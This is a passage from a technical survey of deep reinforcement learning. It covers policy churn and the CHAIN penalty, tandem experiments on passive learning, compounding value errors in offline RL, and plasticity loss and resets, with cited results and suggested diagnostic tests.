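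Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so the upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, and training has raised the probability of an action to 1.15 times its original value. If churn then raises it by another 10 per cent, the ratio becomes 1.265. If the action has a positive advantage, clipping sets this state's gradient to zero when it appears in a mini-batch again, so the objective does not move the ratio back.

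This has many chances to happen. In the PPO implementation that Tang and Berseth used, the agent collects 2,048 steps and goes through them ten times, in 32 mini-batches each time, which makes 320 updates. Each step is used in only 10 of these updates and is exposed to churn in the other 310. If churn raised the probability of an action by 1 per cent per update, the ratio would reach 1.36 after 31 updates. The experimenter can detect the problem by computing the ratios for all 2,048 steps at the end of the round instead of relying on the share of clipped steps in each mini-batch.

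### CHAIN

Tang and Berseth propose a penalty on churn, called CHAIN, that works with most deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The critic minimises its usual loss plus

$$\lambda_Q \times \text{average of } \left[\,Q_{\text{now}} - Q_{\text{before}}\,\right]^2 \text{ over the reference batch}$$

where $Q_{\text{now}}$ is the current critic's estimate, $Q_{\text{before}}$ is its estimate before the previous update, and $\lambda_Q$ sets the strength of the penalty. The actor can have a similar penalty on changes in its policy. The ideal penalty would apply to the weights after the coming update, but these are not yet available, so the method penalises the change that the previous update caused. It requires a second batch of data for every update. Measuring its effect on churn requires a third, because the penalty acts directly on the second.

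CHAIN reduced churn in all the algorithms the researchers examined, and it often improved returns. With Double DQN, it sped up learning and raised final scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Some of the largest gains came from PPO with enlarged networks. The table shows average returns on three simulated robots over six runs of ten million steps. With its standard network of two 256-unit layers, PPO reached 2,238 on Ant, 1,620 on Humanoid and 3,317 on Walker2d.

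| Network | Ant: PPO | Ant: with CHAIN | Humanoid: PPO | Humanoid: with CHAIN | Walker2d: PPO | Walker2d: with CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times wider | 3,014 | 4,917 | 2,998 | 4,831 | 3,795 | 4,668 |
| 4 times deeper | 2,778 | 3,760 | 3,489 | 4,091 | 2,846 | 3,243 |
| 8 times deeper | 3,364 | 4,279 | 2,781 | 4,434 | 3,058 | 3,324 |

The gains in the table range from 9 to 63 per cent. Enlarging the networks also increased PPO's policy churn, which fits the idea that churn makes large agents hard to train. However, even with CHAIN, returns grew much more slowly than network size.

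CHAIN helped little in some other cases. Penalising the critic's churn improved TD3 and SAC only slightly, while penalising the actor's churn often helped, especially for TD3 on Ant. Combining the penalties gave no clear additional benefit. With standard-sized networks, CHAIN improved PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah, but performance on Hopper and Walker2d stayed about the same. The penalty's strength also needs tuning for each group of tasks, even with the researchers' automatic adjustment.

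An experiment with the offline method IQL raises doubts about whether the gains come from breaking the cycle of churn between actor and critic. IQL trains its critic without using the actor, so policy churn cannot affect the critic's targets. But penalising the actor's churn still raised the score in five of six maze tasks, for example from 42 to 50 in a large maze. The penalty must have helped in these tasks in some other way.

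In the same mazes, Tang and Berseth also trained IQL's critic to completion, froze it, and only then trained the actor. Scores fell in five of the six mazes, in one case from 42 to 17.5. This complicates the explanation, because freezing the critic should have helped if a changing critic merely misled the actor. The researchers can only guess at the reason. In the frozen-critic test, then, an actor trained from scratch against a finished critic can do worse than one that learned alongside it.

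A penalty on change might also work by slowing learning down. To check, Tang and Berseth reduced the step size and changed how fast the target network follows the current one, without adding the penalty. Halving TD3's step size lowered its return from 4,059 to 2,775 on Walker2d and from 3,069 to 2,409 on Ant, so slower learning does not explain CHAIN's benefits there. With Double DQN, however, halving the step size raised the scores on both games they tested, from 15.1 to 19.3 on Asterix and from 49.2 to 55.8 on Freeway. Comparing CHAIN with a baseline whose step size has not been tuned may therefore overstate the penalty's contribution.

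### Churn as exploration

Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may be useful because a changing greedy policy tries different actions. They tested this with Double DQN, which normally takes 1 per cent of its actions at random. They removed the random actions, had the agent act with the target network, or did both. The target network changes only once every 7,500 updates, so the agent's behaviour hardly churns when it acts with that network.

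| Network that chooses the actions | 1% random actions | No random actions |
|---|---|---|
| current network | normal performance | often still good |
| target network | sometimes worse | collapse in most games |

Churn and random actions can therefore partly replace each other, and an agent with neither often learns nothing useful. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may explore more consistently, because a changed preference can last for several steps, whereas the next greedy action often undoes a random one.

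The agent needs only a fraction of this churn to explore. In a further test, a separate copy of the network chose the actions, and it was updated so rarely that the agent used 100 to 1,000 times fewer different policies. The effect on exploration was very similar. Advantage learning also trained successfully without random actions, even though it produces less churn.

R2D2 was less robust than Double DQN to removing random actions, and its exploration seemed to suffer in about half of the games. Its runs involve only 40,000 updates, compared with about ten million for Double DQN, so it acts with far fewer policies. Double DQN also kept a period of random exploration at the start of training, even in the runs that later had none.

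These findings can be reconciled with those of Tang and Berseth because the two studies changed different things. Schaul and colleagues removed churn from the agent's behaviour while the learning network continued to churn. CHAIN reduces churn in the learning network itself, and the agent keeps another source of exploration. In the MinAtar experiments, Double DQN took at least 10 per cent of its actions at random, ten times the rate in the Atari experiments. TD3 adds noise to its actions, and SAC and PPO have stochastic policies. Churn may therefore still be useful for exploration despite CHAIN's good results, but the collapse without churn or random actions does not show that the full amount of churn is beneficial.

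In the neural network experiments in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025), rounding PQN's value estimates to multiples of 0.4 reduced churn, but to get competitive results the researchers had to increase the share of random actions from 10 per cent to 25 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man and 30 per cent on Breakout. They consider this an advantage because they can set the rate of random actions directly but cannot control exploration from churn. If reducing churn lowers an agent's return, raising its exploration rate is a simple way to test whether lost exploration is the cause.

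### Adjusting the batch size to policy change

Training can also adapt to the measured amount of change instead of suppressing it. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) compares PQN's greedy actions on 2,048 states before and after updating. If many actions change, the next batch is small so the agent can respond quickly, and if few change, the batch grows to reduce noise. The states come from the data the agent has just trained on, so the measure includes intended changes as well as churn.

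The method scored higher than PQN with its default batch size in all ten Atari games tested, with three runs per game, though some differences were tiny. In five games it beat all the alternatives, which included smaller and larger fixed batches and a schedule based on gradient noise. With a much deeper network, the results were more varied. The human-normalised score rose from 0.27 to 1.69 on Frostbite but fell from 1.88 to 0.89 on Kung-Fu Master. The experiments support treating policy change as a signal for setting the batch size, but they don't isolate the effect of churn.

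### Churn in continual learning

Churn may become more harmful when an agent learns a sequence of tasks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (Tang, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) connects churn to plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to fit new targets. The paper examines the rank of the matrix $K$, the number of independent ways an update can change the outputs. If the gradients for all inputs point in the same direction, the rank is 1, and every update changes all outputs in fixed proportions. The network then cannot correct one prediction without changing the others.

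In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the rank fell over successive tasks while churn increased. A version of CHAIN for continual learning reduces the similarity between gradients for different inputs, which helps keep the rank from collapsing. It outperformed related methods in most of the 24 environments they tested, which included control tasks and simple video games. This is stronger evidence that churn plays a causal role than the correlation alone. But they also prove that the penalty changes the effective step size, so the improvement may not come entirely from lower churn.

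Another approach limits churn through the network's architecture. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* introduces layers that combine a fixed pathway with a trainable one, in proportions that depend on the input. The paper derives an upper bound on churn for these layers and shows that interpolating between the two pathways prevents the rank from collapsing. Without a penalty or resets, the layers performed about as well as the best existing methods, and combining them with such methods preserved the gains.

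## Testing whether the agent's own data corrects its value errors

Churn and greedy selection both leave some actions with wrong values, yet many agents keep improving, partly because acting on a wrong estimate often produces the data that corrects it. An experimenter can find out how much a run depends on this correction by removing it, either by training a copy that never acts or by repeating evaluation and improvement on a fixed dataset.

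### Overrated and underrated actions

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions that end the episode and are worth 10 and 9. If it estimates the second action at 12, it takes that action, receives 9 and lowers the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls below 10 after 11 tries, and the agent switches to the better action. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this corrective feedback in *DisCor*.

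Now suppose the agent correctly values the second action at 9 but estimates the better one at 8. A greedy agent never tries the better action, so the error lasts. If a tenth of its actions are random, it tries the better action in 5 per cent of steps and takes about 140 steps to make the seven tries needed to raise the estimate above 9. Greedy behaviour quickly corrects overestimates, but the agent must explore to correct underestimates.

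An agent learning from a fixed dataset corrects neither error if the data lack the action in question. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) uses the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values a network assigns to unseen combinations of states and actions. These values enter the targets even when every state comes from the data, because a target uses the current policy's action in the next state, and the data may not include that action there. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) notes that ordinary off-policy algorithms often fail on fixed data because they rely on further interaction to correct such errors.

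Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated hopping robot with DDPG, the algorithm TD3 builds on. One agent collected data, and another learned from that data without collecting any of its own. The learner did much worse than the collector when the data came from an expert, when the dataset was large and varied, and even when both agents trained on the same growing buffer. In this last case, the collector's value estimates were stable, but the learner's diverged.

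### The tandem experiments

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the shared-buffer experiment into a general test, using a setup they call a tandem. An active Double DQN agent plays an Atari game and learns as usual. A passive copy starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but plays only to measure its score.

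Across 57 games, the passive copy generally failed to learn well from data that were sufficient for the active agent. Pong was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and the choice between them often has no lasting effect. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75 per cent of states on average. This disagreement came with a large gap in score, but disagreement alone does not prove harm, since greedy actions also change often in successful agents. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took and agreed less about the others. In about 12 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew during training.

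A second version, the forked tandem, gives the passive copy a better start. The researchers trained an agent normally for part of the run, then split it into two with identical weights. The active agent stopped learning but kept playing, while the passive one continued to train on the new data. In all but the easiest games, the passive agent's score soon collapsed, even though it began with a good policy and trained on that policy's own data. When it trained on a frozen replay buffer instead, its score fell more slowly, probably because the buffer contained actions from many earlier policies.

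Several control experiments count against simple explanations of the gap:

| Change to the passive agent | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| targets computed with the active agent's networks | overestimation disappears, but the gap narrows only slightly | bootstrapping from its own bad estimates |
| Sarsa or observed returns after the fork | score still collapses | overestimation from the maximum |
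| new random weights at the fork, trained on observed returns | score never exceeds random play | unsuitable features inherited from the active agent |
| more updates for each active update | score gets worse | too little training |
| a different optimiser for both agents | both improve, but the gap remains | the choice of optimiser |

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a deep network's extrapolation to actions that are rare in the data, and that bootstrapping only amplifies it. Other results support this. The gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions, but not when the game became more random, which adds no new actions to the data. It also narrowed greatly when the passive network learned the active network's values for all actions, including those not taken. The passive network matched the active one when only its last layer was trained passively.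 Restricting training to the last layer also sharply reduced churn in experiments by Schaul and colleagues.

The forked agents trained on observed returns predicted the returns of the actions in their data well, so they would pass a frozen-policy test limited to those actions, but acting greedily on their values ruined the policy. The same failure occurs in Young and Sutton's small problems, and here it happened with a full-sized Atari network. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore warn against explaining DQN's success as approximate policy iteration, since even one greedy step after a seemingly successful evaluation can fail. Unlike such a step, DQN collects new data while its policy is changing, so an account of the loop has to include data collection.

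*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) repeated the forked experiment and found that the learning rule mattered more. Scores still fell when the agent learned from observed returns or bootstrapped from actions in the data, but on most games they fell less than with Q-learning.

### How much of its own data an agent needs

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed the resulting experience into its training batches. The performance gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data was its own, and disappeared when half was.

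A small share of the agent's own data is not always enough to correct its value errors. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained two Double DQN agents on the same batches from a shared buffer, with one agent playing only 10 per cent of the episodes. Across 55 Atari games, that agent scored far below the other. Members of a ten-agent ensemble, each collecting a tenth of the shared data, fell behind a single agent by a similar amount. Larger buffers helped on two of four simulated robot tasks but left most of the gap on Atari.

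In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the same dependence in DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes. In a maze, the states on the active agent's final path had appeared a median of 650 times in the data, compared with 37 for the tandem copy's. The copy had reached states that its model predicted badly. Giving the copy the active agent's model at every training step removed most of the gap on one task but left a large gap on another, so errors in the policy mattered too.

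Another kind of passive agent, which had the active agent's complete buffer from the start, usually recovered when it could add 10 per cent of its own data. A schedule that collected such data only when the model's predictions became unusually poor needed an average of 5.7 per cent across 31 tasks. Data from an exploring agent also helped, because they covered more states. Training only on the later, better half of the buffer made performance worse.

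The two agents can differ only slightly at the start. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) replayed a language model's stored training responses to reproduce its training run. With small numerical differences in the updates, the replayed model followed the original until about step 600, then its performance dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

### An error that grows over several rounds

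Offline learning is convenient for studying how errors compound, because the experimenter can change the number of rounds without changing the data.

A simple example has three states, A, B and C, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent starts in A, where it can stop for a reward of 5 or move to B for no reward. In B it can stop for a reward of 4 or move to C for no reward. In C it takes either a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky one with an average reward of −5, and the episode ends. The agent that collected the data always moved to C, where it took the safe action every time except once, when it tried the risky action and happened to get 10. Policy evaluation on this data therefore values the risky action at 10 in every round, which is 15 too high.

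| Round | Policy in A | Policy in B | Policy in C | Estimated return from A | True return from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| data collection | move | move | safe | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 | stop | stop | risky | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | stop | move | risky | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | move | move | risky | 8.1 | −4.05 |

The first improvement step selects the overrated risky action in C. It also selects stopping in A, which is optimal, so the error does no harm yet. The next evaluation bootstraps from the risky action and values C at 10, so moving there from B looks worth 9 and the policy chooses that move. One round later, the policy moves from A to B instead of stopping, and the return falls from 5 to −4.05. With fixed data, the error stays, but an agent that could act would now try the risky action. If it received −5, the average would drop to 2.5, and stopping in A would look best again.

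Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the process with a formula. If the evaluation makes the same error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ for every policy, that error acts as an extra reward:

$$\hat Q_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Each round of improvement therefore also makes the policy better at collecting errors. In the example, the extra reward of 15 comes after two steps, so it adds 0.81 × 15 = 12.15 to the true return of −4.05, which gives the estimate of 8.1.

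### One round compared with many

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three schedules on standard offline datasets for simulated robots. The one-step version evaluates the policy that collected the data and improves it once. The multi-step version repeats complete rounds of evaluation and improvement, and the iterative version alternates single gradient steps on the critic and the actor. All three penalise the policy for moving away from the data. The table gives average scores over ten runs, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

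| Robot and data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium policy | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random policy | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
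| Walker2d, random policy | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random policy | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One round was clearly better on all three medium datasets. The iterative version often improved at first and then got much worse, unless the penalty was strong. With a strong penalty, the three schedules performed about equally well.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish two causes of value errors. The first is distribution shift, in which a changed policy takes actions for which there is little data, so even a new critic evaluates it inaccurately. The second is iterative error exploitation, the process in the three-state example, in which training reuses the same data and critic, and the policy repeatedly favors actions whose values are overestimated. To separate the two, they took policies from iterative runs on HalfCheetah and trained new critics for them on separate data collected by the original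 policy. The new critics became less accurate as the policies moved away from the data, which is evidence of distribution shift. But they did not overestimate values as the original critics did, so that bias came from repeatedly reusing the same data and critic.

More rounds can also spread correct information, as they did in the earlier two-state problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that further rounds help when the data cover the important actions well, or when the original policy is so poor that its values carry little information about good behaviour. On HalfCheetah, adding a surprisingly small amount of data from the medium policy to the random data made one round better than more rounds.

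Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, report gains from several improvement steps, but the steps are of a different kind. They train a chain of actors with one critic. The first actor stays close to the dataset's actions, each later one stays close to the actor before it, and the agent uses the last. The critic bootstraps only from the first actor, so the method adds improvement steps without evaluating the later policies.

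On nine datasets, a chain of four actors averaged 79.9 over a range of moderately large total step sizes, compared with 41.9 for a single actor. With smaller total steps, the averages were much closer, at 69.1 and 66.6. The first actor in the longer chain takes a quarter of the total step, which keeps the critic's targets closer to the data. More cautious evaluation may therefore explain part of the gain. In a control where the later actors all stayed close to the first, the average was about the same, though individual tasks differed widely. With an IQL critic, longer chains sometimes collapsed on expert data where a single step worked well. These results therefore do not contradict those of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who repeated evaluation as well as improvement.

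### When an agent's own data fail to correct errors

Acting on an estimate corrects it only if the training target is more accurate than the estimate. In the two-action example, the target was an observed reward. If a bootstrapped target is wrong, more visits to the state train the estimate toward the wrong value.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states in which only the four lowest states give rewards. If the agent acts at random, it visits the top state in every episode but each of the lowest states in only a quarter of them, even though all the other values depend on the lowest states. If the agent stored each state's value separately in a table, it would eventually correct the errors. With function approximation, the states share parameters, so the frequent updates to higher states, which use wrong targets, can also make the values of lower states less accurate.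 Training the lowest states first and then moving up the tree needs only a few rounds.

They also prove that, for some problems with $2^H$ states, Q-learning on its own data needs a number of rounds that grows at least as fast as $\gamma^{-H}$, even when its features can represent the optimal values almost perfectly. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and about a million states ($H = 20$), however, $\gamma^{-H}$ is only about 8, so the theorem alone does not imply very slow learning at common discount factors.

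Kumar and colleagues gave the network every possible transition in small problems, so poor exploration could not explain its errors. When they weighted these transitions by how often the latest policy visited them, the value error could settle far above zero. This happened less often when the weights came from a replay buffer, but the error sometimes rose suddenly and the return dropped, even when the policy had been close to optimal. For long periods, the error tended to grow most in the states the agent visited most.

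Their remedy, DisCor, trains a second network $\Delta$ to estimate the accumulated error of each value, and gives less weight to examples with unreliable targets:

$$\Delta(s,a) \leftarrow |Q(s,a) - y| + \gamma \Delta(s',a'), \qquad \text{weight} \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma \Delta(s',a')}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the critic's target, $a'$ is the greedy action in $s'$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights differ. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 5$, an example whose next value has an estimated error of 1 counts about six times as much as one with an error of 10. On ten robot manipulation tasks learned together, DisCor's success rate was 50 per cent higher than SAC's. The benefit was small on easier robot benchmarks. Prioritised replay did poorly on the manipulation tasks, possibly because some of the large errors it favours come from bad targets.

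In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in an agent that was still collecting data. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk and set aside 5 per cent of its steps for testing. They later reset the simulator to the states in those steps and took the current policy's action. The critic's loss was higher on the held-out steps than on the training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. Overestimation increased as the number of critic updates per environment step rose from 1 to 8 and then 16. New data prevented lasting divergence, but severe early overestimates took a long time to fade.

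More updates thus let errors grow between corrections. Voelcker and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of each batch with transitions that a learned model predicted for the current policy's actions. This kept training stable at eight updates per step without periodic network resets.

### Running the test on a failing algorithm

To test whether an agent's own data corrects its value errors, the experimenter trains a passive copy of the agent, with different initial weights, on the same batches in the same order. The copy's test episodes never enter the replay buffer. In a third run, the experimenter trains an active agent from the copy's initial weights to check whether those weights alone explain any poor performance by the copy.

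| Active agent | Passive copy | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails, but recovers with some of its own data | the algorithm depends on corrective feedback |
| succeeds | fails even with half of its own data | unlucky initial weights or another difference between the runs |
| fails | fails at about the same time | the shared data or the learning rule |
| fails | keeps learning | the condition of the active agent's network |

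A gap between the two agents is normal, because passive copies often fail even when the active agent learns well. The gap becomes useful when the experimenter compares it with the gap in a stable run of the same algorithm, or measures how it changes with the number of updates per step.

To test whether value errors compound, the experimenter saves the replay buffer before the failure and splits it in half by episode. The experimenter uses one half to run one, two, four and eight complete rounds of evaluation and improvement, with the same penalty for leaving the data each time, and the other half to train a new critic for each resulting policy. The experimenter then compares both critics' estimates with measured returns.

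| Return as the number of rounds grows | New critic on the other half | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| falls in the first round | any result | one of the two steps already fails alone |
| rises, then falls | overestimates much less than the reused critic | repeated selection of the same errors |
| rises, then falls | also inaccurate | distribution shift |
| rises and levels off | accurate | no sign of compounding on these data |

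An online agent can correct some of its value errors with new data, so a decline on fixed data is not enough to explain an online failure. The experimenter should repeat the test, adding new episodes from the current policy after each round. If the decline disappears, the online agent may need more new data per update. If it persists, the agent's own data are not correcting the error, and the experimenter should check how accurate the bootstrapped targets are in rarely visited states.

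## Testing whether the network can still learn after many rounds

Each round of evaluation and improvement gives the critic new values to learn, starting from the weights left by earlier rounds. After many rounds, those weights may leave the network unable to fit even accurate targets. To test this, an experimenter can stop the loop, hold the data and targets fixed, and compare how well a network from late in training and a newly initialised one learn to fit them.

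### The value-improvement path

In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) describe value-based reinforcement learning as a long sequence of regression problems. A value-improvement path is a sequence of value functions in which no value decreases from one function to the next and the last function is optimal. Exact policy iteration produces such a path, and approximate methods roughly follow one. The critic has to fit each function well enough to find the next, although most of them are only intermediate steps towards the optimal one.

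In the two-state problem, the values of A and B were (10, 11) in round 1, (10, 20) in round 2 and (18, 20) in round 3. Suppose a linear critic has a single feature, proportional to the round 1 values. It can fit the round 3 values almost exactly, as (18.1, 19.9), but its best fit to the round 2 values is (14.5, 15.9). Features can therefore fit the values at the beginning and end of a path but not those in between.

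A neural network can change its features, but may also specialise them too much for the current values. Dabney and colleagues saved Double DQN networks every two million frames on 57 Atari games. They then retrained only a linear output layer on each checkpoint's features and measured how well it could fit the value functions of up to 15 earlier and 15 later checkpoints. Agents whose features fitted future value functions better generally scored higher. Also training the network to predict the values of past policies improved this fit and roughly doubled the mean and median scores.

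### Measures of plasticity loss

Features that suit old values are a temporary obstacle if the network can still learn new ones. With plasticity loss, that ability itself declines.

The most direct measure is how well a network fits new targets within a fixed number of updates. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) used the outputs of randomly initialised networks as targets. They trained checkpoints of DQN and two algorithms derived from it for 50,000 steps on states from the replay buffer, then recorded the remaining squared error. In most Atari games, later checkpoints fitted the targets modestly worse than earlier ones.

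This error partly reflects the size of the network's outputs. A critic that predicts values near 100 has to lower them all before it can fit targets near 0. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by setting the targets close to the network's current predictions:

$$y = f_\theta(x) + \sin(u), \qquad \text{plasticity} = \frac{\text{loss before training} - \text{loss after training}}{\text{loss before training}}$$

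Here $u$ is a random angle for each input. Since $\sin^2(u)$ averages 1/2, every network starts with a squared error of about 0.5. If training reduces this error to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8.

Feature rank measures how many independent directions the outputs of the last hidden layer use. The experimenter collects these outputs for a batch of states in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the outputs extend in each direction. One common definition counts how many of the largest singular values are needed for their squares to make up 99 per cent of the sum of all the squares. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.5, the square of the largest makes up 98.8 per cent of the sum and the squares of the largest two make up 99.8 per cent, so the rank is 2. When the rank is very low, the output layer can hardly distinguish one state from another.

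Inactive units are another sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the layer's average, and calls the unit dormant if the score is at or below a threshold $\tau$. In a layer with average absolute activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so only the last unit is dormant at $\tau = 0.1$. In the paper's DQN agents, the share of dormant units grew throughout training, and units that became dormant usually stayed dormant.

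Feature rank and the number of inactive units are easy to track during a run, but they cannot replace the fitting test. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) shows that feature rank, the number of saturated units and the size of the weights can each correlate positively or negatively with plasticity, depending on the task.

### Comparing a late checkpoint with a new network

The experimenter stores a few thousand states and assigns each a target. They then train a late checkpoint and a newly initialised network of the same architecture on the same batches in the same order, with the same optimiser and number of steps. The data and targets stay fixed, so neither policy improvement nor bootstrapping can affect training during the test. If the late network fits the targets clearly worse, its difficulty in learning persists even without the loop.

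Training the network to match the outputs of a random network tests its general ability to learn, while training it to match the values predicted by a successful agent tests whether it can learn what the task requires. A network from late in training may do worse than a new one on the random targets but better on the agent's values, because its features already suit the task. Repeating the test with a fresh optimiser state shows whether the problem is in the weights or in the optimiser's stored averages.

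Sokar and colleagues ran this comparison with the values of a well-performing DQN agent as targets. The late network had many dormant units and came from an agent that made one update per environment step, four times DQN's usual rate. The late network's performance got worse as it trained on the targets, while the new network improved steadily.

Some decline in the ability to learn is normal, as the modest losses in most Atari games show. The experimenter should therefore also test checkpoints from a successful run of the same algorithm. If those checkpoints have declined as much, plasticity loss alone does not explain the failure.

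### Representation collapse in PPO

Most early work on plasticity loss examined critics trained with bootstrapping and replay. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) looked for it in PPO, which trains on fresh data. They used six Atari games and four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with five runs per setting and separate networks for actor and critic. They strengthened the non-stationarity by increasing the number of passes over each batch while keeping the learning rate and the clipping limit fixed.

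The inputs to the actor's last hidden layer grew in every environment. The actor's feature rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight combinations of robot and activation function. More passes accelerated both changes, and performance collapsed in three games and on three robots. With fewer passes, the collapse came later but still happened if training continued long enough. The number of passes is an imperfect measure of non-stationarity because it also affects the number of updates and how closely the networks fit each batch.

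A high feature rank in the critic does not guarantee that the actor can still learn. In the game Phoenix, the actor collapsed while the critic's rank was still high. In most environments, the critic's rank fell substantially only after the agent began to play badly and rewards became rare. The exception was Gravitar, where rewards are rare from the start and the critic's rank collapsed first.

After a collapse, all units in the actor's last hidden layer were inactive, so its output depended only on the constant bias terms. The actor chose actions nearly at random, with the same probabilities in every state. Its entropy, a common measure of exploration, was high, so monitoring entropy alone would not have revealed the problem. Both networks had also become worse at fitting random targets, and the agents did not recover.

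PPO's clipping does not limit churn, and Moalla and colleagues show how serious this becomes when only one feature remains. Suppose the actor chooses a good action with probability

$$\pi(\text{good}\,|\,s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \phi(s)}}$$

where the feature $\phi$ is 1 in state $x$ and 3 in state $y$. At $\theta = 0$ the probability is 0.5 in both states, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ clipping should stop it at 0.6. Training on $x$ raises $\theta$ to 0.405 before the probability there reaches 0.6. By then, the probability in $y$ is 0.77, which is 1.54 times its original value instead of at most 1.2. Clipping has long since stopped the updates from $y$, but those from $x$ keep pushing its probability up.

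When a network has many independent features, updates on different states interfere less with each other. In the Atari runs, the probability ratios showed no clear relation to feature rank while the rank was high, but they fell far below the lower clipping limit once the rank became very low. The researchers therefore limit their causal claim to the period around the collapse.

As a remedy, they penalised changes in the inputs to the hidden units between the new policy and the one that collected the data. The penalty raised the feature rank, kept the probability ratios closer to the limits and prevented collapse in Phoenix and NameThisGame, the two games where they examined it most closely. Sharing hidden layers between actor and critic also helped in these games but made the collapse worse in Gravitar. When they removed 90 per cent of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there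 too.

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that how much plasticity PPO loses also depends on how widely the policy spreads its actions. An experimenter who compares checkpoints from different runs should therefore check whether the policies were equally random.

### The dispute over high update ratios

Off-policy agents can learn from less experience if they make more gradient updates per environment step, but at high update ratios they often stop improving. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) attributed this to overfitting on early data. The researchers had a SAC agent collect 100 steps of experience on a simulated four-legged robot, then update 100,000 times on that data before normal training began. The agent had still not recovered after almost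 a million further steps.

In another experiment, an agent with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first agent's replay buffer learned quickly. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not use it.

Their remedy is to periodically reinitialise some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. The table shows the effect on three agents. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs. Atari scores are fractions of human performance, and scores on the robot tasks have a maximum of 1,000.

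| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari, 100,000 steps | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC | simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ (a version of SAC that learns from images) | simulated robots | 569 | 762 |

Resets more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. Periodically emptying the replay buffer was very harmful, so the benefit depends on relearning from old data.

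In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated the early-training experiment on a simpler task, with 1,000 steps of data and 25,000 to 100,000 updates. The critic's values diverged even for the states and actions in its training data, where overfitting should have made them accurate. Agents given more early updates took longer to start learning, but many eventually did after unlearning the extreme values. Others remained stuck with a low feature rank, which may explain why the agents in the original experiment never recovered.

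The researchers suspect that the critic first overrates actions missing from the data, and that the momentum of the Adam optimiser then amplifies the error. Keeping the actor close to actions in the data reduced the divergence but did not eliminate it. They also divided the critic's features $\phi$ by their length before the output layer:

$$Q(s,a) = w^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\lVert \phi(s,a) \rVert}$$

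The value then cannot exceed the length of $w$, however large the activations in earlier layers become. This prevented the divergence, and agents started learning immediately after 100,000 early updates.

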